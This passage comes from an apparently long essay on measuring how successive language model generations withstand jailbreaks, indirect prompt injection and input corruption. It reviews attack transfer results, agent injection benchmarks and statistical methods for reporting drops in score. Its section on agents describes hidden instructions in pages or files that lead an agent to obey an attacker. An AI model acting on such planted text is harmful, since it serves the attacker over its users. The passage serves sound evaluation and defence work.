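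Backward transfer tests, which take attacks found against a newer model and replay them on an older one, help to decide between these explanations. Nobody could have fixed Gemma 1 against attacks found on its successors, yet those attacks succeeded against it in only 4.7% to 7.9% of cases, compared with 21.3% for attacks found against Gemma 1 itself. Most of the attacks were evidently specific to one model. The low success rate of replayed attacks on Gemma 4, between 1.4% and 2.8%, is therefore weak evidence that Google had fixed the earlier weaknesses.

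The replays also show how much old attacks can understate a new model's weakness. Replayed attacks succeeded against Gemma 3 in 4.5% to 6.7% of cases, while attacks from new searches succeeded in 33.7%. The attacks found against Gemma 2 had succeeded against that model in 19.0% of cases, so a tester who only replayed them would have concluded that Gemma 3 was about three times as hard to attack as Gemma 2, when the new searches indicated that it was easier to attack.

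The replayed attacks on Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 did worse than plain requests, which succeeded in 11.3% and 4.6% of cases. This may be partly because each collection includes attacks that failed against their original target. If so, the replay rates understate how often a successful attack carries over.

The result again depends on how success is defined. Between 44% and 46% of the replayed attacks on Gemma 3 avoided a refusal, but few produced harmful content. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have made transfer between generations look common.

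### Agents under attack

Agents also face indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message that the agent reads while working. The agent may then obey the attacker, fail at its own task, or both. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) says a test needs to measure task success without an attack, task success under attack, and attack success. An agent that did nothing would have a perfect attack success rate of zero, and only the two task success rates would show that it had failed. The paper criticises InjecAgent, an older test, for reporting only attack success and for using simple attacks that are becoming obsolete against newer agents.

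Task success has the same baseline problem as any other score. *ChatInject* (2025) reports a relatively small loss for Llama 4 and explains that the model completed few tasks to begin with, so it had "less headroom to lose". The size of the loss also depends on the version of the attack. Qwen-3 completed 80.7% of its tasks without an attack and 22.9% to 52.4% with one, a loss of 28 to 58 points.

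*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 computer tasks, such as debugging and deploying software, with and without hidden instructions. The attack success rate averaged 19.6% and ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. It correlated only weakly (−0.28) with general ability as measured by MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, so those scores account for about 8% of the variation between models. No model refused outright in more than 1% of its runs, so differences in refusal can explain little of the variation here, although more frequent refusal explained much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search.

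Models that took more steps to do their tasks without an attack tended to have higher attack success rates (a correlation of 0.50). Within a single model, however, Nguyen and colleagues found no relation between the length of a run and whether it went wrong. This counts against the explanation that longer runs give an agent more chances to read the hidden instructions, because that should also have made a single model's longer runs go wrong more often.

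An agent's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. In a subset of cases where attacks often succeeded, adding protective instructions to the prompt cut the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. A change to the standard instructions could therefore be mistaken for an improvement in the model.

Testing with fixed attacks understates the risk for agents too. *Indirect Prompt Injections* describes a multi-stage test of defences, in which each stage looked for attacks that earlier stages had missed. One defence stopped every attack in the first stage, but the total attack success rate against it reached 30% by the end. The rate against another defence rose from 8% to 75.5%.

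Human attackers adapt, but it is difficult to get them to put equal effort into attacking every model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked agents built on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could switch freely between the anonymised models, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. The models' settings also differed, with thinking enabled for only three, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

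The success rate in the competition also depends heavily on the denominator. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts, but 12.8% of those that participants submitted for judging. Dziemian and colleagues also published 95 attacks that had worked against a Qwen model but against none of the closed models in the competition. A fixed test made up of those 95 attacks would give each of these closed models an attack success rate of zero.

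### How far scores move without an attack

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three successive releases from each of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, without attacking any of them. Scores changed by 8.0 points on average between adjacent releases, ignoring direction. Testers therefore need to measure a new clean score for each release, as well as its score under attack, instead of reusing the clean score from an earlier release.

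To see how much of this could be due to chance, Fan and colleagues simulated releases whose true scores never changed, and found that the measured scores still changed by an average of 2.2 points. The simulation treats the results as independent, but every release answered the same 200 questions per test, so the comparison with 2.2 is a rough guide and not a formal test.

An 8-point error in the baseline can badly distort the measured drop. If a tester took the newer model's clean score in the running example to be 82% instead of 90%, its drop would appear to be 10 points instead of 18, and its relative drop 12% instead of 20%.

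Of the 40 changes in the audit, 19 (47.5%) were declines. The gains were larger than the losses, so the average change, calculated from the published scores, was a gain of about 2.3 points. The largest average change was from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, where all five scores fell, by an average of almost 12 points. Truthfulness fell from 51.3% to 24.7%. These two generations share an architecture, so scores can shift substantially between releases without a change in design.

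Some of the change between releases may come from how the audit scored answers. It cut replies off after 64 tokens, although one of its three prompt formats called for reasoning before the answer. A release that writes longer explanations could lose points just because its replies were cut off before the answer. The models were also small, with at most 12 billion parameters, and four of the five tests were modified versions of the originals.

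Bosnjakovic (2026), in *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, found a much more consistent trend, also without attacks. Using methods from personality testing, the audit had models fill blanks in short passages with one of five options, ranked by how much they showed an undesirable trait, such as telling users what they want to hear or giving weak claims equal weight. Across four major version changes, the newer model showed less of the trait in 26 of 30 comparisons. Within the same generation, newer models did so in 12 of 22, about what chance would give.

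The two audits measured different things. Many of the traits Bosnjakovic measured are forms of flattery or deference, which developers may have worked to reduce, while Fan and colleagues used multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests of other qualities. Bosnjakovic also tested mostly large commercial models. Three of the steps in Fan and colleagues' audit changed the main version number, and by their published scores only 8 of the 15 results for those steps improved, so the distinction between major and minor versions doesn't explain the disagreement.

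Counting only the direction of each change may also make Bosnjakovic's trend look stronger than it is. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Haiku 4.5, the average score for giving weak claims equal weight fell from 1.45 to 1.40 on a scale of 1 to 5, and this counts as much as a large improvement. Bosnjakovic ignored differences below a minimum size when comparing companies, but the count of 26 includes differences of any size. The paper's p-value of 0.00003 treats the 30 comparisons as independent, but they come from only four pairs of models, and several of the traits overlap. If each pair counted once, four improvements out of four would give a two-sided p-value of 0.125.

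### Weaknesses in safety evaluations

Differences between releases are often no larger than the errors in the tests. Beyer and colleagues describe how these errors arise at every stage of a safety evaluation. Common sets of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500 items, and researchers often use only some of them. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the true success rate could plausibly be between 42% and 58%. That range accounts for chance in which requests were chosen, but not for randomness in the model's replies or differences between test requests and real ones.

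Small technical choices add to the uncertainty. When Beyer and colleagues ran one attack on Llama 3.1 8B under several reasonable set-ups that differed in details such as numerical precision and conversation format, the success rate varied from 71% to 85%. Without a system prompt, it was 47%. Successive releases often need different conversation formats, so a tester can't always use identical settings.

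Unequal attack budgets are another problem, so Beyer and colleagues want researchers to hold either the budget or the success rate constant. Holding the success rate constant resembles Loftus's horizontal comparison.

Judges may also treat models differently. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges on more than five million replies and found that their disagreement varied by up to 24% from model to model. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of a judge's errors:

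measured rate = hit rate × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

The hit rate is the share of harmful replies that the judge marks as harmful, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless replies that it marks as harmful. In one example, attacks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from both. It makes more false alarms on one system and misses more harmful replies from the other, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%.

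False alarms matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose that attacks on each of two models succeed 2.7% of the time and that a judge catches every success. If the judge also wrongly flagged 5.6% of the second model's harmless replies and none of the first's, the measured rates would be 2.7% for the first model and about 8% for the second. That difference is as large as the gap between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco's requirement that four of five judges agree makes such an error less likely, but Franco has not had people check the results on a large scale.

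Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against their own position. Strong attacks are expensive to run, and small sets of requests let more researchers take part. A sample of 50 requests is enough to detect a very large effect. Judges are improving, and other areas of machine learning have advanced quickly with flawed measures. This defence works for large differences, such as the 18-fold rise in persuasion between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which even a modest sample could detect, but it doesn't help with small ones. Under tree search, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 were 18 successes apart in 7,826 attempts each, a gap that chance alone could easily produce.

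## How to report a comparison

In the running example, a developer could truthfully advertise the newer model's smaller relative drop, and a competitor could truthfully reply that the model loses more points. For decades, medical researchers have studied how people react to this kind of choice, because a drug's benefit can also be described in relative or absolute terms.

### How readers judge relative and absolute figures

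If 10% of untreated people break a hip within three years and 5% of people taking a drug do, the drug cuts the risk by half (a relative reduction) or by 5 percentage points (an absolute one). This example comes from Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information* (2011), a review by Akl, Oxman and colleagues of 35 studies of how people respond to such figures. People perceived the same reduction as larger in relative form (by 0.41 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary) and found it more persuasive (by 0.66). These are moderate effects. People understood the two forms about equally well, and health professionals reacted much as consumers did. None of the comparisons measured what people went on to do.

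In *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) reviewed 101 studies of people without medical training. In 14 of 17 findings, relative figures made people more willing to act than absolute figures did, and the other three showed no significant difference. They also rated the evidence that relative figures make a treatment seem more effective as strong, but only two findings support that rating.

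Reporting successes instead of failures can also affect how people judge an improvement. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, 68% of general practitioners said yes to a drug described as halving their risk of dying from cardiovascular disease. Only 18% said yes when the same drug was described as raising their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. The second description also gave the baseline, so the experiment can't separate the effect of stating the baseline from the effect of reporting successes. A developer whose model improves from 98% to 99% accuracy can likewise report either those figures or a halved error rate.

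Readers who see only a relative figure have to guess the baseline. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, tested how well readers guess, using two versions of a BBC News story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. One version reported a 50% lower risk for people who ate more mushrooms, and the other reported a fall from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. Readers of the first version who estimated the higher risk (19 in 100) were wrong by 16 points on average, while readers of the second who recalled it were wrong by 6. Recalling a number is easier than guessing it, but researchers who publish only a relative drop make their readers guess.

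Farmer and colleagues also asked readers of the second version for the relative reduction. The most common answer was 10%, which is the reduction in percentage points. The question was ambiguous, but the answers suggest that people easily confuse the two figures.

Absolute figures don't prevent every mistake. In *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, most dentists misjudged the benefit of a treatment in either format, because they overlooked how few untreated patients (4 in 100) would lose several teeth.

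CONSORT, a widely used checklist for reporting randomised medical trials, recommends reporting both absolute and relative effects when the outcome is yes or no, such as death or survival. Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) explain in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* that neither gives a complete picture alone. A small relative effect on a common outcome may matter more to public health than a large relative effect on a rare one. According to *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios*, earlier reviews found that only 8% to 20% of trials followed this guidance, and that trials reported absolute effects much less often than relative ones.

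### How far this applies to models

These experiments tested people reading about health, so they are only indirect evidence about engineers reading test results. But the Cochrane review found no difference between professionals and consumers, so it would be unwise to assume that expertise protects anyone.

Relative figures probably exaggerate less for accuracy than for medical risks. The baseline risk in medicine is often small, so the relative figure looks much larger than the absolute one, as with 50% and 5 points for the hip drug. Dividing by a high clean score changes the number much less, so the newer model's loss is 20%, or 18 points. The two figures differ widely when the baseline is low, as with GLM-5.2's loss of 9 points, or 56%, on Toolathlon. Attack success rates are also usually low, so the choice of figure matters more for them.

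Medicine also has a reason to report relative effects, but it may not apply to models. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of CONSORT, notes that relative effects are generally more stable than absolute ones across different levels of baseline risk. A doctor can therefore apply a trial's relative effect to a patient whose risk is higher or lower than that of the trial's participants. The relative effects of attacks and corruptions may not be as stable, since AlexNet and ResNet-50 lost very different shares of their right answers when tested on the same damaged photographs.

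A comparison of model generations differs from a clinical trial most in its design. A trial assigns people to groups at random, so the groups differ at the start only by chance, whereas two model generations start from different scores because one is more capable. The attack is like the treatment in a trial, and the two models are like subgroups of patients, such as men and women. Hopewell and colleagues advise researchers who compare subgroups to test whether the effects differ from each other, not whether each effect is significant. They warn that such tests often have too little data to detect a real difference. In one survey they cite, 35 of 50 trial reports analysed subgroups, but only 42% of those tested whether the effects differed.

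CONSORT's rule to report both figures still makes sense for models. Readers can also use them to calculate the baseline, since 15 points divided by 25% gives the older model's clean score of 60%. But the rule doesn't settle which model is more robust when the two figures rank the models differently.

### Standard errors for the example

Suppose the invented test in the running example has 500 questions. Under attack, the older model loses 90 of its 300 correct answers and gains 15 new ones, which leaves 225. The newer model loses 100 of its 450 and gains 10, which leaves 360.

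Another 500 questions of the same kind would give slightly different drops. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired analysis for two models that answer the same questions, which means subtracting their scores on each question before calculating the standard error. The same method works for one model with and without an attack. Each lost answer counts as 1, each gained answer as −1, and every other question as 0. The average of these values is the absolute drop, and with n questions,

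standard error of the drop = √([(lost + gained) / n − drop²] / n)

For the older model, (90 + 15)/500 is 0.21, and subtracting 0.15² leaves 0.1875. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0194, or about 1.9 points. The newer model's is also about 1.9 points. Treating the clean and attacked scores as coming from different questions would give larger standard errors, 3.1 and 2.4 points, because this ignores how many questions have the same result both times.

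The newer model lost 3 points more than the older one. If the two models' errors are independent, the standard error of this difference is √(1.94² + 1.94²), or about 2.7 points. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or −2.4 to 8.4 points. It includes zero, so the test has not established which model loses more.

The attacked scores are much easier to rank. The gap between 45% and 72% is 27 points, with a standard error of 3.0 (again assuming independent errors) and an interval from 21 to 33. Chance in the choice of questions could not plausibly explain a gap this large.

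The difference in drops is too uncertain to be evidence that the models are equally robust, since the newer model's true drop might be 8 points larger. To claim equality, a tester would have to decide beforehand what difference is negligible and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such tests. The running example would fail one with a margin of 3 points.

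Miller also recommends calculating in advance whether a test is large enough. If losses and gains are as common as these and errors are independent, a tester would need about 3,300 questions for an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference between the drops.

Reporting a separate interval for each model doesn't solve the problem. Hopewell and colleagues call this a common error in trials, where readers need an interval for the effect itself. In the example, two drops 6 points apart would have overlapping intervals even though the difference was statistically significant. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly concludes that one error bar per model on a leaderboard cannot in general settle every comparison.

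### Resampling the questions

The standard error of 2.7 points assumes that the two models' losses on individual questions are uncorrelated. This is doubtful when both models answer the same questions. If the attack makes some questions confusing for any model, the two drops rise and fall together, and part of the chance variation cancels out in the difference between them. With a correlation of 0.3, the standard error would be 2.3 points. But if the newer model mostly loses hard questions that the older one never got right, the losses fall on different questions and the correlation can be negative. A correlation of −0.1 would raise the standard error to 2.9 points.

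Bootstrap resampling avoids having to guess the correlation. A computer draws 500 questions at random from the original 500, allowing repeats, and keeps together each question's four results, for both models, with and without the attack. It then recalculates each model's drop and the difference between the two drops. After several thousand such draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval.

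Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages. The difference between two absolute drops is also a simple average, so a tester can subtract one model's drop from the other's on each question and use the paired formula. The bootstrap is more useful for ratios such as the relative drop.

### An interval for the relative drop

The relative drop depends on two uncertain numbers, the clean score and the attacked score, which vary together because they come from the same questions. Resampling handles this automatically, but there is also an approximate formula. If r is the share of its clean score that a model keeps, then for each question the tester calculates

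e = attacked result − r × clean result

where a result is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The standard error of the relative drop is then

√(average of e² / n) / clean score

The older model keeps 75% of its score. For this model, e is 0.25 for the 210 questions it still answers correctly, −0.75 for the 90 it used to get right but now gets wrong, 1 for the 15 it newly gets right, and 0 for the rest. The average of e² is 0.1575, which gives a standard error of 3.0 percentage points and an interval from 19% to 31% around the relative drop of 25%. For the newer model, the standard error is 2.1 points and the interval runs from 16% to 24%.

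The difference between the relative drops is 5 points in the newer model's favour, with a standard error of 3.6 if the errors are independent. Its confidence interval also includes zero, so 500 questions are too few to show which model is more robust by either measure.

On the log-odds scale, however, the newer model's drop is larger by 0.65, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.97, which excludes zero. We therefore can't use a significance test to choose between the scales, because it only shows whether a ranking on one scale could be due to chance.

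*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards institute NIST, shows how explicit statistical models can separate the sources of variation in test results and estimate how hard each question is. It uses generalised linear mixed models, which usually work in log-odds when answers are either right or wrong. A tester who fitted such a model to the running example would probably conclude that the newer model lost more. This would be correct in log-odds, but the report would need to state that the loss is measured on that scale.

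### Errors that resampling can miss

Many tests contain groups of related questions, such as several questions about one passage or several rewordings of one problem. Treating these questions as independent makes the results look more precise than they are. Miller found that allowing for the groups in DROP, a reading test, raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A tester who tries 20 rewordings of each of 500 questions should resample the 500 questions, each with all its rewordings, rather than the 10,000 individual answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* takes this approach and cites a 2026 paper by Messing, which found that typical standard errors are 40% to 60% too small.

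A model's random choice of words adds further variation, which testers can reduce by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In one of Miller's examples, asking twice cuts the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. More repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature just to make its answers less random. Lowering it can change the score itself, and in another example it triples the variance that repeated answers can't remove.

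Neither method accounts for how much an attacker's success varies by chance from one search to the next. Resampling the results of one search would not have shown how widely Mitra's three searches against Gemma 2 differed. Testers therefore need to run several independent searches against each model.

### A minimum report

NIST has also drafted voluntary guidance on automated benchmark tests, known as AI 800-2. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft treats analysis and reporting as one of the three stages of an evaluation. For a comparison of robustness, a report needs at least the following:

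- the counts of questions that each model lost, gained, and got right or wrong both times
- the clean and attacked scores and both drops, with intervals for the differences between models
- the results at several attack strengths
- how the tester adapted the attack to each model, and how much effort it was allowed and actually used
- what else changed between the generations, and any differences in settings

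The counts matter most, because readers can use them to calculate measures that the researchers didn't choose. But they don't show whether both models lost the same questions, so a file with every result is even better. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, uses a table of results for each item instead of a pair of summary scores.

Researchers should also state which measure they chose before they saw the results. CONSORT recommends that trial researchers specify in advance whether they will analyse a final value or a change from baseline. For a model, the equivalent choice is between the attacked score and the drop. Otherwise, a developer could calculate every measure and publish the most flattering one.

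A report should describe how the attack ran, which can differ from the plan if, for example, the search stops early or the model returns empty replies. Medical trials need the same care in describing treatments. The 2025 version of CONSORT added an item on how researchers actually administered each treatment, after reviews found that many trials described only the plan. In one review of 102 trials of weight-loss surgery, only 14% reported how surgeons performed the operation in practice.

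The table below is a filled-in report for the running example. The test results and the details of the attack are invented. The intervals follow from the counts, assuming that errors are independent between models.

| | Older model | Newer model | Newer minus older (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 500 | same 500 | |
| Right both times | 210 | 350 | |
| Lost under attack | 90 | 100 | |
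| Gained under attack | 15 | 10 | |
| Wrong both times | 185 | 40 | |
| Clean score | 60% | 90% | 30 points (25 to 35) |
| Attacked score, up to 10 changed words | 45% | 72% | 27 points (21 to 33) |
| Absolute drop | 15 points | 18 points | 3 points (−2.4 to 8.4) |
| Relative drop | 25% | 20% | −5 points (−12 to 2) |
| Log-odds drop | 0.61 | 1.25 | 0.65 (0.32 to 0.97) |
| Score with up to 5 changed words | 52% | 82% | 30 points |
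| Score with up to 16 changed words | 38% | 60% | 22 points |
| Score with up to 30 changed words | 27% | 45% | 18 points |
| Adaptation of the attack | separate search on this model | separate search on this model | |
| Tries allowed per question | 50 | 50 | |
| Average tries used | 22 | 31 | |
| Final scoring | one fresh answer to the chosen wording | same | |
| Settings | standard prompt, no thinking | same | |
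| Other changes | | new attention design, twice the training text, new post-training, 40% more parameters | |

The newer model scores higher at every strength. The horizontal comparison also favours it, since it takes 14 changed words to lower its score by as much as 10 lower the older model's. But each score has a standard error of about 2 points, so a gap of four words is too small to rely on.

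### Matching claims to evidence

| Claim | Measure | Design | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Works better under attack" | attacked scores, with an interval for the gap | a separate attack on each model with the same budget, at strengths the user expects to face | the newer model does, by 27 points |
| "Loses less of what it had" | a drop on a scale chosen in advance, with an interval for the difference | the same questions for both models, fresh clean scores, several attack strengths, and a check on shared-correct items | unclear in points and as a share; the older model loses less in log-odds |
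| "Has the more robust architecture" | attacked scores or drops, with intervals that cover variation between training runs | both designs trained several times with the same data, recipe and size, then attacked separately, ideally from similar clean scores | untested, because data, training and size also changed |

A well-worded claim for the example would read, "When an attacker could change up to ten words per question and searched separately against each model, the newer model answered 72% of 500 questions correctly and the older one 45%, a gap of 27 points (95% interval 21 to 33). The newer model fell 18 points from its clean score of 90%, and the older one fell 15 points from 60%. The test was too small to show which model loses more in points or as a share of its clean score, but the newer model's drop in log-odds was larger. The models also differ in training and size, so these results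 do not show which architecture is more robust."
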